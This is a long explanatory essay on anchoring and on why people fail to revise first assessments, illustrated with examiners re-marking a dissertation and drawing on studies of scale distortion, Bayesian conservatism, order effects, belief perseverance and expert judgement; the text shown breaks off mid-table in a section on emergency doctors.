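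Bahník, who had worked with Strack on the supportive study, later tried a simpler test. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. For instance, if a high anchor for a car's price brings expensive cars to mind, people should name a more expensive model. Their examples did not follow the anchors in this way.

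In a 2013 paper, Daniel Mochon and Shane Frederick reported another awkward result. Comparing an anchor with the price of a satellite navigation device shifted people's later estimates of a camera's price about as much as comparing it with the camera's own price. People shouldn't learn much about cameras from facts about navigation devices.

Röseler and colleagues describe selective accessibility as falsified, which may go too far. Harris and colleagues also concluded that some of the tests used to support the theory had a weak theoretical basis, so failing them doesn't disprove it. Still, the direct evidence is too weak to treat selective memory as the standard explanation of anchoring. An examiner may well remember faults more easily than strengths after giving a low mark, but these experiments don't show that the mark causes this.

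### When the scale itself shifts

Frederick and Mochon's own explanation, which they call scale distortion, is that the anchor changes how people use the numbers but not their impression of the object. For example, someone may think 1,000 pounds is a reasonable weight for a giraffe. After considering 15 pounds, they find 1,000 enormous, so they choose a smaller number for the same imagined giraffe.

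The best evidence that an anchor affects how people use a scale comes from people who estimate two things in a row. An estimate of a raccoon's weight pulls a later estimate of a giraffe's weight towards it, even though nobody has compared the two animals. The effect usually disappears if the second answer is on a different scale. The result with the camera and the navigation device also fits this explanation, since both prices are on the same scale.

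Whether this is right matters a great deal for marks. If the initial 52 has distorted the scale, the examiner may have taken full account of the appendix and now think as well of the dissertation as a colleague who read it complete. But 68 feels like higher praise than it used to, so the examiner writes 60. The examiner's comments and ranking of the dissertation against others would be as favourable as the colleague's. Only the mark would be too low, but the student could still lose out because degree classes and pass marks depend on numbers.

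Scale distortion should also wear off quickly, because each new number on the same scale replaces the last. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this on 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, including the Eiffel Tower and a football pitch, participants watched a kind of slot machine produce a random number from 1 to 1,000, then judged whether the object's length, height or distance was more or less than that many metres. After all 13 comparisons, they estimated the actual measurements in the same order, so twelve other questions about metres separated each anchor from its estimate.

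Going from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised the average estimate by about 234 metres (95 per cent confidence interval 173 to 294). This is roughly equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.23, well below the 0.36 found with the wheel but large for a random number with so much between it and the estimate. The immediately preceding estimate had a much smaller and less certain effect, about 35 metres for each 1,000-metre difference, although it should have had the stronger effect if scale distortion were the cause.

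Bahník mentions some ways to rescue scale distortion theory. Participants may have remembered the anchors, or already formed an estimate while making each comparison. They may also have treated every object as having its own scale, but then the theory would apply much more narrowly than its supporters had thought. It remains a good explanation of why one estimate affects the next, even if it can't account for most ordinary anchoring.

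Familiarity with the scale may also matter. A marker who has used a 100-point scale for twenty years presumably has a firmer sense of what 68 means than a student has of a giraffe's weight in pounds. Lewis and colleagues point out that anchors still influence people who know a scale well, which is easier to explain by those people avoiding extreme changes than by a shift in the scale.

### Taking the number as a hint

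People may also move towards an anchor because they think it is informative. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a house is worth more or less than £400,000 probably has a reason for choosing that figure. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that it is rational to treat such a question as a clue if you know little about the answer.

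People seem to treat anchors as hints, since relevant anchors had a stronger effect than openly random ones in Li and colleagues' pooled studies. But hints can't fully explain anchoring. Bahník's participants watched a machine generate their anchors at random. In an experiment by Strack and Mussweiler, described in the blog post *Anchoring and Adjustment*, people estimated when Einstein first visited the United States. Although nobody could mistake 1215 for a helpful clue, the years 1215 and 1992 influenced estimates as much as 1905 and 1939 did.

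A colleague's mark is an obvious hint, but an examiner's own earlier mark is less obviously one, because the examiner already knows the reasons behind it. If the examiner still remembers those reasons, the mark adds no information. If they last read the dissertation six months ago, the old mark may be the best remaining record of what they thought, and relying on it would be sensible. The hint explanation therefore predicts that old marks gain influence as memories fade, and that an examiner who knows the 52 came from an incomplete copy will discount it.

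### When it is worth stopping early

Lieder and colleagues also offer a different view of insufficient adjustment. Thinking takes time, and each further improvement to an estimate may be worth less than the last, so someone who stops before reaching the best possible answer may be making good use of limited time. They call this behaviour resource-rational.

A simplified version of the trade-off looks like this:

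total cost of n steps = (cost per mark of error × initial gap × rⁿ) + (cost per step × n)

Here r is the fraction of the gap that remains after each step. The best place to stop is the n with the lowest total penalty. For the dissertation, the initial gap is 68 − 52 = 16 marks. Suppose each round of reconsideration halves the remaining gap, so r is 0.5. Suppose also that each mark of error adds 1 unit to the penalty and each round adds 3.

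| Rounds of thinking | Mark | Cost of error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 60 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 66 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 67 | 1 | 12 | 13 |

The total penalty is lowest if the marker stops after two rounds, with a mark of 64 and three-quarters of the gap closed. If each round carried a penalty of 5 units instead of 3, it would be best to stop after one round, at 60, the mark in the original example. If the penalty per round stayed at 3 but the penalty for errors in the mark doubled, perhaps because students often appeal, it would be worth going on to 66.

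An examiner who knew the gap was 16 marks could go straight to 68. Because examiners don't know the gap, they have to decide how much thought a typical revision deserves. Someone who always stops after two rounds will leave a quarter of every gap, so the number of missing marks grows with the gap. Lieder and colleagues cite evidence that the bias does grow as the anchor gets further from the truth, though more slowly once the anchor is already unrealistic.

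Lieder and colleagues report that their full model accounts for ten known features of anchoring, including the puzzling finding that payment helps with some anchors and not others. This is impressive, but some of the findings they review now look doubtful. They cite evidence that time pressure and mental load reduce adjustment, and that people who enjoy thinking adjust more. But the four time-limit experiments found no effect of time pressure, and the later evidence on load and enjoyment of thinking is mixed at best. In a companion paper, Lieder's team found that people relied more on anchors when they were penalised for taking longer, but Röseler and colleagues question whether the unusual task in that study measured anchoring at all.

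Even if the model is right, an examiner who stops adjusting a mark at a rational point may still get it wrong. Further thought takes effort from the examiner, but most of the harm from an error falls on the student. An examiner who considers only the effects on themselves will stop earlier than the student would like, and might have no reason to revise the mark at all.

### Telling the explanations apart

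The explanations lead to different predictions about what would bring the revised mark closer to 68. There is little evidence on whether any of them holds for people's own earlier numbers.

| Explanation | What should reduce the shortfall | Closest evidence about people's own numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the first plausible mark | Criteria that leave fewer marks defensible | Adjustments from self-generated anchors tend to fall short |
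| Avoiding extreme changes | Making large changes seem normal | Supplied anchors only |
| Selective accessibility | Thinking about the work's strengths | Supplied anchors only |
| Scale distortion | Marking a range of other work in between | One estimate can shift the next on the same scale |
| Taking the number as a hint | Knowing that the first mark had a poor basis | Supplied anchors only |
| Resource-rational stopping | Making errors more costly or thinking easier | A prize moved revised estimates away from the anchor when people knew the direction |

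Some of these predictions would be easy to test. Researchers could ask examiners to revise their mark for the completed dissertation and also rank it against several others. If the ranking matched that of examiners who had the complete dissertation from the start, but the mark was still too low, scale distortion would be the most likely cause. If both were too low, the examiners probably hadn't revised their opinion of the work enough.

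Another experiment could vary how far the first mark has to move. Suppose some examiners first see an incomplete copy that they mark at 40, others see a less incomplete copy that they mark at 52, and the complete dissertation deserves 68. If examiners stop at the first plausible mark, both groups should end up at about 60. If they always stop after two rounds of thinking, the first group should reach 61 and the second 64. These differences are small, so the experiment would need many examiners.

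## When does later evidence fail to move a first assessment?

Later evidence fails to move a first assessment enough when the assessment changes less than the evidence warrants, so we first need to know how far it should move. Suppose a reviewer scores a grant proposal 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and then receives a specialist's report that, on its own, would support an 8. If the report is as reliable as the reviewer's own reading and their errors are independent, the revised score should be the average, 6.5, as with the two equally accurate examiners described earlier.

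This answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of new evidence. When errors follow a bell curve and the reviewer has nothing else to go on, the theorem reduces to a weighted average:

revised score = first score + weight × (new signal − first score)

weight = error variance of first score ÷ (error variance of first score + error variance of new signal)

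The error variance is the average squared error, so a less reliable score has a larger one. With equal variances, the weight is 0.5 and the right score is 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. If the specialist's typical error is twice the reviewer's, the report's error variance is four times as large, its weight falls to 0.2, and the right score is 5.6. If the reviewer only skimmed the proposal and has twice the specialist's typical error, the weight is 0.8 and the right score is 7.4. A reviewer who moves from 5 to 5.6 could therefore be stubborn or have good reason to doubt the specialist's score.

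Each new report should also get less weight as evidence accumulates. Once the reviewer has reached 6.5 from two equally reliable sources, a third, equally reliable source pointing to 8 should get a weight of one third, which moves the score to 7. The theorem requires the reviewer to move 1.5 points for one report and only half a point for the next, even though this looks like growing resistance to evidence. A report that only repeats what the reviewer has already counted should get no weight.

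### Evidence that adds and evidence that replaces

The specialist's report added to a first reading that was still worth something. But sometimes new evidence shows that the first score had no proper basis. For example, the funder's website may have attached the wrong file, so that the reviewer gave the 5 to somebody else's proposal. If the right file looks like an 8, the revised score should be 8, because a reading of the wrong proposal deserves no weight.

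A revised score of 6.5 is then a full revision in the case of the specialist's report, where the control score is also 6.5 and the share of the gap closed is 1. It is half a revision in the case of the wrong file, where the control score is 8 and the share is (6.5 − 5) ÷ (8 − 5) = 0.5. Moving halfway toward new evidence can be exactly right, but it is a mistake if the old evidence no longer counts, even though it feels fair-minded.

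Many corrections change only part of the basis for an assessment. Suppose a reviewer gave a paper a 5, the average of a 3 for methods and a 7 for writing, but gave the 3 because they had overlooked a control group. If the methods deserve a 9, the writing score stays at 7 and the new average is (9 + 7) ÷ 2 = 8. A reviewer who recorded only the overall 5 will find it hard to recalculate the score later.

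The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* describes a respectable family of views on which people should not revise a belief without a good reason, partly because human minds are limited. These views don't justify keeping the first assessment in the case of the reviewer with the wrong file, because having the wrong file is an excellent reason to revise it.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) point out in *Perseverance of Social Theories* that in real life it is usually impossible to say how much a challenge should change a belief. The exception is when all the evidence behind the belief turns out to be worthless, in which case the belief should return to what it was before. Psychologists have therefore studied two situations, one where they can calculate the right amount of change and one where they can withdraw evidence they have already given.

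### Moving the right way, but not far enough

The correct answer can be calculated in a poker chip problem that the psychologist Ward Edwards made famous. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to estimate the probability that this is the mostly red bag.

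A red chip is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to come from the mostly red bag. A blue chip counts equally strongly the other way, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones and leave a surplus of four:

odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1

probability = 29.6 ÷ 30.6 ≈ 0.97

Typical answers are between about 0.7 and 0.8. An answer of 0.7 would be correct after a single red chip, so people who give it are treating a surplus of four chips as if it were one. An answer of 0.8 corresponds to a surplus of about 1.6 chips. Edwards called this conservatism. His review *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, describes the changes in opinion as orderly and usually proportional to the Bayesian ones, but too small. As a rule of thumb, he wrote, people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

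In the three experiments reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966), people revised their estimates less than the evidence warranted. The shortfall did not depend on their initial probabilities and stayed about the same as the amount of evidence grew, but it was larger when each piece of evidence was more informative. If that pattern carries over to marking, examiners are most likely to underuse decisive corrections.

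The arithmetic is weaker evidence that people were making a mistake than it appears. The correct answer of 0.97 is so close to the top of the scale that people have almost no room to err upwards, so even random errors will lower the average. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, list several other explanations. People may misjudge how informative each chip is, judge single chips well but combine them badly, dislike extreme answers, be unused to stating probabilities as numbers, or anchor on the starting belief of 0.5. The psychologist Lola Lopes brought answers closer to Bayes' theorem by having people say first which way a piece of evidence pointed and then how strongly. This suggests that at least some of the shortfall came from trouble handling the evidence rather than from attachment to the first belief.

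Corner and colleagues propose another explanation, that participants may doubt the draws are random. That doubt would be justified, because experimenters in these studies often chose the chips by touch. In their simulation, a participant assumes that the chip shown has only a 60 per cent chance of matching the colour that an honest random draw would have produced. Each red chip is then only about 1.17 times (0.54 ÷ 0.46) as likely if the bag is mostly red as if it is mostly blue. After eight red and four blue chips, the probability that the bag is mostly red is about 0.66, which is even more cautious than the typical answer.

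So a rational sceptic could look conservative, but only by being very sceptical. To justify an answer of 0.75, a participant would have to believe that about one chip in three showed the wrong colour. Corner and colleagues ran no new experiment, but they suggest letting participants draw the chips themselves to see whether conservatism disappears. Until someone separates scepticism from error, the bookbag studies show that people move less than they would if they took the experimenter's numbers at face value, but not how much of that shortfall is error. The same uncertainty applies when an examiner discounts a correction from an interested party, such as an author's rebuttal.

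### Does the first item win, or the last?

Under Bayes' theorem, the order of the evidence does not affect the conclusion. Eight red chips followed by four blue ones support the same conclusion as four blue followed by eight red, so if people reach different conclusions from the two sequences, at least one is wrong. Researchers can therefore look for undue influence from early evidence by comparing the two conclusions, without calculating the right answer.

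In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read students a list of words describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Other students heard the same words in reverse order. Those who heard "intelligent" first formed a better impression of the person. Psychologists call it primacy when earlier items have more influence and recency when later items do. Asch thought the early words changed the meaning of the later ones. For example, "critical" sounds like a sign of good judgement after "intelligent" but like fault-finding after "envious".

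Asch's result is often taken to show that first impressions win, but plenty of experiments have found recency. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to explain both in their belief-adjustment model, published in its full form in 1992. It has a single updating rule:

new belief = old belief + weight × (evidence − reference point)

When people judge whether evidence supports or opposes a claim, belief is scored from 0 to 1 and evidence from −1 to +1, with a reference point of 0. In the simplest version, the weight on negative evidence equals the old belief, and the weight on positive evidence equals 1 minus the old belief. The same negative evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

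Suppose an examiner begins at 0.5 on the claim that a thesis deserves to pass, then reads one good chapter (+0.4) and one bad one (−0.4). If the good chapter comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, then falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.42. If the bad chapter comes first, belief falls to 0.3, then rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. In both orders, the final belief lies on the side of the chapter read last. The difference between the two results is 0.16. In this version, the difference always equals the product of the two strengths (here 0.4 × 0.4), so more sharply opposed evidence should produce more recency.

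Two good chapters each remove a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt, so their order makes no difference. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) derived this prediction for auditors, who update their view of a company's accounts as they gather each piece of evidence. Order should matter to them only when some of the evidence is favourable and some isn't. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found that later items counted for more when the evidence was mixed. This recency effect was larger when the items were further apart, as the model predicts, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

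When people estimate a quantity, as in scoring, the reference point is their old belief. The rule has the same form as the one for the grant proposal, and the result depends on how the weight changes. Suppose a reviewer receives three equally reliable signals, two of 5 and one of 8, whose average is 6. If the reviewer gives the second signal a weight of a half and the third a weight of a third, the final estimate is 6 in any order. If the weight is always a half, the estimate is 5.75 when the 8 comes first and 6.5 when it comes last, which is recency. If the weights fall too quickly, the early signals keep too much influence, which is primacy.

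Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people become less sensitive to evidence as a series gets longer, which pushes long series towards primacy. They also predicted primacy in short, simple tasks where people give a single judgement at the end, because people then tend to start from the first item and adjust once for all the rest. Asch's lists were tasks of this kind. People who report a new judgement after every item should usually show recency if the evidence is mixed.

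Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park divide the cases differently. According to Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), they argue that judgements formed as information arrives tend towards primacy, while judgements put together later from memory tend towards recency. This seems to reverse Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction, but the two may be compatible, because someone can form an impression while reading without reporting it. The apparent conflict makes it hard to predict what a particular examiner will do.

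Breaking evidence into pieces can also change a conclusion, even when the order stays the same. In an experiment by the economist Sarnoff, participants saw four signals about an unknown state and gave a probability after each one. They ended up with substantially more extreme beliefs than people who judged from a summary of the same signals. An examiner who revises a mark after every new document may therefore reach a more extreme mark than one who reads the whole file first, whereas conservatism would suggest the opposite.

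So order effects don't reliably favour first assessments. When people revise step by step on mixed evidence, which is the closest of these tasks to changing a mark, there is better evidence that they give too much weight to the latest item than to the first.

### When the evidence turns out to be false

First assessments appear to persist much more in experiments that withdraw the evidence behind them. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments in which 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told participants that they had done well or badly. The web page *Belief Perseverance* gives the supposed scores as 10, 17 or 24 out of 25. The experimenters then explained that they had set the scores at random in advance, so the scores did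 not reflect anyone's ability.

Participants understood and accepted that their scores were false, but those who had "succeeded" continued to rate their ability higher, and to expect better results in future, than those who had "failed". In the second experiment, observers watched both the test and the explanation, and they also kept their impressions of the people taking the test. This matters for evaluators because the observers had no pride at stake. Participants generally did correct their views of themselves when the experimenters not only told them the scores were false but also described belief perseverance and how it might be affecting them.

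Later experiments found the same thing with false impressions of people's persuasiveness and logical reasoning. Anderson and colleagues then tested whether it would also happen with a general theory based on almost no evidence. Of the 70 Stanford students in their first experiment, 60 read two case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Half of the 60 read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones. All 60 wrote a page explaining the link between risk preference and success. Most of them then learned that the experimenters had invented the crucial information and did not know the true relationship.

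The students next estimated what percentage of risky choices good and bad firefighters would make. A comparison group who had seen no evidence either way thought the figure would be 25.5 percentage points higher for good firefighters. After the debriefing, everyone should have estimated roughly that difference.

| Case studies suggested | Not told the cases were false | Told the cases were false | No evidence either way |
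|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-takers succeed | 51.8 | 36.0 | 25.5 |
| Cautious people succeed | −14.2 | −1.3 | 25.5 |

If we use the undebriefed students' scores as the initial scores, debriefing closed about 0.6 of the gap in the top row and 0.3 in the bottom row. These shares are rough because each undebriefed group and the comparison group had only 10 students. On a combined measure of belief, the drop after debriefing was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two debriefed groups was very clear.

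The students seem to have believed the debriefing, since all of them could describe it accurately afterwards and none voiced suspicion. They thought the cases no longer mattered because they considered the relationship obviously true anyway. One student who had seen risk-takers succeed warned the experimenters that the study wouldn't work, because nobody could be persuaded of the opposite.

### How an explanation outlives its evidence

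That student had presumably pictured a firefighter charging into a burning building while a timid colleague stood by. Students in the other group had presumably pictured a careful firefighter weighing the dangers while a reckless one blundered in. Neither story depends on the two case studies. Anderson and colleagues propose that an explanation continues to support its conclusion after the fact it was meant to explain has been discredited.

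Their second experiment tested this with 60 students. All read the case studies, but only some had to write an explanation before learning that the cases were false. The table below gives the difference between students who had seen risk-takers succeed and students who had seen cautious people succeed. If debriefing had worked perfectly, the difference in the last two columns would be about zero.

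| What students estimated | Not told, no explanation | Told, after explaining | Told, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices by good minus bad firefighters, in percentage points | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same difference on new test questions | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Success of new trainees, on a scale from −4 to 4 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Beliefs persisted without a written explanation, but they persisted more strongly with one. On the new test questions, 84 per cent of the original distance remained among students who had explained the link, compared with 45 per cent among those who hadn't. The effect was significant for the three measures combined, but not for the first row alone. Each group had only ten students, and no group wrote an explanation without being debriefed, so the percentages for the explainers are based on a starting distance taken from other students.

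Anderson and colleagues hesitate to call this persistence irrational. Thinking about firefighting may remind someone of real facts they had neglected, and those facts remain true when the case studies turn out to be false. This is a good defence of any one student's belief, but it can't justify the beliefs of both groups. Random assignment led them to opposite conclusions about the same occupation, so they can't both have moved closer to the truth.

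The same thing can happen in an examiner's report. Suppose an examiner sees a low score on a student's statistics test and writes that the dissertation's weak analysis reflects a poor grasp of the subject. The score then turns out to belong to another student. The examiner can easily delete the score, but a poor grasp of the subject still seems to explain an awkward paragraph on page 40.

Good and bad first impressions may not persist equally. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, cite a 2012 study by Coker in which consumers kept favourable attitudes formed from positive reviews even when they knew the reviews were wrong. Negative reviews had no matching effect. Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021), in *First Impression Bias*, found that share analysts made optimistic forecasts for a firm that had done especially well in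 the year before they began covering it, and pessimistic forecasts for a firm that had done especially badly. Unlike Coker's consumers, the analysts seemed to give more weight to bad impressions, as people usually do. The data come from real forecasts by professionals, but they can't show whether the analysts misread later news or gave too much weight to old news.

### Reading contrary evidence as support

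People may keep their first assessment because they ignore new evidence, or become more confident in a mistaken one because they misread it. In a 1964 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, about 90 people watched blurred pictures slowly come into focus. Less than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture eventually identified it, compared with more than half of those who started with a slightly blurred one, even though everyone's picture ended equally sharp. Early guesses apparently interfered with recognition, though viewers may just have stopped looking for alternatives.

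In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) recount this experiment and then build a mathematical model of misreading. Suppose a dissertation is either strong or weak, and an examiner initially considers the two equally likely. Each chapter gives a signal that is right with probability θ. Once the examiner leans one way, they misread a contrary signal as supportive with probability q, but they always read supportive signals correctly. The examiner is unaware of the misreading and otherwise applies Bayes' theorem correctly.

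Suppose θ is 0.75, q is 0.5, and the dissertation is strong but has a poor first chapter. In the invented run below, the examiner misreads half of the contrary signals.

| Chapter | Actual signal | What the examiner sees | Examiner's probability that it is strong | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Weak | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Strong | Weak | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Strong | Strong | 0.25 | 0.75 |
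| 4 | Weak | Weak | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Strong | Weak | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 6 | Strong | Strong | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Four of the six chapters were strong, so the correct probability that the thesis is strong is 0.90. The examiner counted four weak chapters and is therefore 90% sure that the thesis is weak. If the strong chapters had come first, the examiner would have had no early lean towards "weak" to protect.

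Reading more chapters may not correct an examiner who wrongly thinks a dissertation weak. If each chapter points to the right answer with probability θ = 0.75, and the examiner misreads contrary chapters with probability q = 0.5, the next chapter will seem to confirm the mistake with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. Because this is more than a half, the examiner's belief moves further from the truth on average. Rabin and Schrag show that this happens whenever q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which is a third in this example. Even with unlimited evidence, an examiner who starts undecided has about a 13 per cent chance of ending up certain of the wrong answer.

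Nearly all of that risk comes from cases where the first signal is misleading. The chance of a permanent error is about 48 per cent in those cases, compared with about 2 per cent when the first signal is right. With q still at 0.5, the overall risk rises to 34 per cent when signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, and falls to 2 per cent when they are right 90 per cent of the time.

The model also implies that people who change their minds are likely to be too cautious in their new opinion. An examiner who thought a dissertation weak for five chapters and has only just decided it is strong probably misread some good chapters. If so, the case for "strong" is better than the examiner realises.

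All these figures depend on q, which Rabin and Schrag chose for illustration. They also rest on the assumptions that q stays constant however confident the examiner becomes and that nobody rereads a chapter in a new light. And people don't always misread in the same direction. When something falls short of expectations, they may see it as closer to what they expected than it really was, or as further away (Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong, 2019). A slightly disappointing chapter from a star student might seem better than it is, or much worse.

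The best evidence for misreading in Rabin and Schrag's review is an experiment that John Darley and Paget Gross published in 1983. Seventy undergraduates judged the reading level of a nine-year-old girl after seeing her play in either a well-off suburb or a poor part of a city. Students who saw nothing else put her at grade 4.29 if they had seen the suburb and 3.90 if they had seen the city, a gap of 0.39. The other students also watched a video of her answering questions, some well and some badly. Their ratings were 4.67 and 3.71, so the same video widened the gap to 0.96.

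A better-known 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had similar results. They gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty research on whether it deters crime, and both sides said that reading it had strengthened their views. Rabin and Schrag note that a later study had more mixed results. Also, people who already disagree may judge research by different standards for reasons other than their current beliefs about the death penalty. Darley and Gross avoided this problem by creating the initial difference themselves.

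A teacher can also count the same earlier opinion of a student twice. Using what they know about the student to interpret an unclear answer is sensible. But if they give a good student the benefit of the doubt and then treat the resulting high mark as new evidence that the student is good, they become more confident without having learned anything from the answer.

### What makes a first verdict stick?

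Ambiguous evidence is the best-supported cause of failed revision, although I would call that support moderate because much of it comes from small student samples. Darley and Gross's two groups moved further apart after watching the same video of a girl getting some questions right and some wrong, a performance that left plenty of room for interpretation. In an experiment on financial advice by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, almost two-thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model in which people interpret unclear signals as confirming what they already believe. Rabin and Schrag expect less misreading of multiple-choice answers, because a teacher can hardly interpret them in more than one way.

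There is also moderate evidence that later evidence fails to move a first assessment when people already have a causal story for it. Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to explain the firefighter cases, and explaining made beliefs more persistent on the combined measure. The sample was small, but there is a plausible reason for the effect.

The evidence that written justification is a separate cause is weaker, because the students who explained the link had to do so in writing. The first experiment suggests that the content of the explanation matters more than the act of writing it. Everyone wrote a page, but the beliefs of students who only restated the case studies survived the debriefing less well than those of students who offered a general principle. However, students were not assigned to the two kinds of explanation, and the same comparison in the second experiment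 was not significant. If the pattern is real, an evaluator should find it easier to take back "three references are missing" than "the candidate doesn't take scholarship seriously".

Public commitment clearly isn't necessary for a first assessment to persist, although people mention it most readily because backing down in front of others is embarrassing. Ross and colleagues' observers had no verdict of their own to defend in public, and Anderson and colleagues collected beliefs anonymously. Anderson and colleagues also cite an earlier study with the same materials in which beliefs persisted even though nobody had stated them before the debriefing.

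Committing to a first assessment can also make people less likely to change it. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had people judge the lengths of lines while hearing other people's wrong answers. Participants who had first written down their own answer went along with the group much less often. This was true whether they had signed the sheet or expected to throw it away, so writing the answer down seems to have mattered more than making it public. The experiment is weak evidence about failed revision because the later information was other people's opinions, not new facts about the lines. Those opinions were also wrong, so participants who kept their first answers were more accurate.

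## Are experts less prone to anchoring?

Experts are prone to anchoring in their own fields. They are probably somewhat less prone than novices doing the same task, but the evidence for this difference is much weaker. Most participants in the experiments described so far had little reason to know the length of a river or the weight of a giraffe. Estate agents, judges and doctors are trained and have seen many similar cases, so a stray number ought to matter less to them.

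### Estate agents and a listing price

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale published two experiments in which estate agents and students toured a house and estimated its value. In each experiment, everyone valued the same house, but the researchers gave people different listing prices. *The Anchoring Effect* (Townson, 2019), a dissertation that pools 84 results on anchoring, lists the correlations between listing price and valuation.

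| | Students | Estate agents |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.64 (48 people) | 0.60 (21 people) |
| Second experiment | 0.60 (54 people) | 0.52 (47 people) |

The agents were slightly less affected both times, but there were only 68 of them in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also denied using the listing price, so asking professionals whether a number influenced them is a poor way to find out.

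It is less clear that the agents made a mistake. Real listing prices are often informative, and the agents didn't know that the researchers had chosen this one. Giving it some weight was reasonable, even if they didn't realise they were doing it.

Later work on property is mixed. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, which also compared agents with students, reports an anchoring index of 0.67 for the agents, nearly twice the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune. But Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, tested whether appraisers follow a valuation by an anonymous earlier expert and found only a small, statistically insignificant shift towards it. For an examiner, a colleague's mark is more like an earlier expert's valuation than like a listing price.

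### Lawyers and loaded dice

The psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether legal professionals would follow a number they knew to be meaningless. In the last of three experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), 52 junior lawyers read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They rolled dice to decide what sentence the prosecutor would demand. The dice were loaded, so the demand was always either three or nine months. The lawyers said whether this demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence themselves.

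Englich's 2006 review, *Blind or Biased?*, reports that 79 per cent of the lawyers called the demand irrelevant to their decision. Those who rolled the higher number still gave longer sentences. A 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, puts the effect at 0.80 standard deviations. The experiment had 52 participants, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 0.2 to well over 1.

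The other two experiments had similar results. In one, 39 judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read that the prosecutor's demand was a random number, and the effect was 0.71. In the other, 42 legal professionals got a call from a journalist asking whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than one year, or than three years, and the effect was 0.83.

There seems to be no direct replication of the dice experiment. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) criticise this line of research because journalists rarely phone judges to suggest a sentence, real judges hear from both the prosecution and the defence, and nobody makes them say whether a demand is too high before they decide. Having to make that judgement first may matter a great deal, because anchoring disappeared in an earlier experiment when participants didn't have to evaluate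 a courtroom heckler's demand.

Imhoff and Nickolaus therefore ran a more realistic test with 475 law students. The students read a manslaughter file containing a police report, witness statements and closing arguments. The prosecution demanded 105 or 153 months and the defence 27 or 75, and the students simply chose a sentence. Both demands influenced them, but their order made no difference. The pattern of answers suggested that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. With anchors this realistic, following either could be a sensible use of information, as Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge.

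The evidence that judges anchor extends beyond 52 junior lawyers to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. In a series of studies described in Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie's *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, misleading reference numbers affected both damages and sentences in hypothetical cases.

Some evidence also comes from real sentences. Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, found that judges in Cook County, Illinois, gave 13 per cent longer sentences after sentencing someone for first-degree murder. The effect was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and severity of charge. The long murder sentence may have acted as an anchor, but a murder trial could also leave a judge angrier or more worried about crime.

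### Emergency doctors and an intake note

The largest study of anchoring in medicine concerns a diagnosis rather than a number. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined 108,019 visits by heart failure patients with shortness of breath to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors can easily miss.

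Before a doctor sees the patient, a nurse records the reason for the visit. The note mentioned heart failure in 4.1 per cent of cases, while the others typically listed only something like "shortness of breath". The table compares the two groups, adjusting for age, medical history, some risk factors for clots, the individual doctor and other differences.

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
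|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
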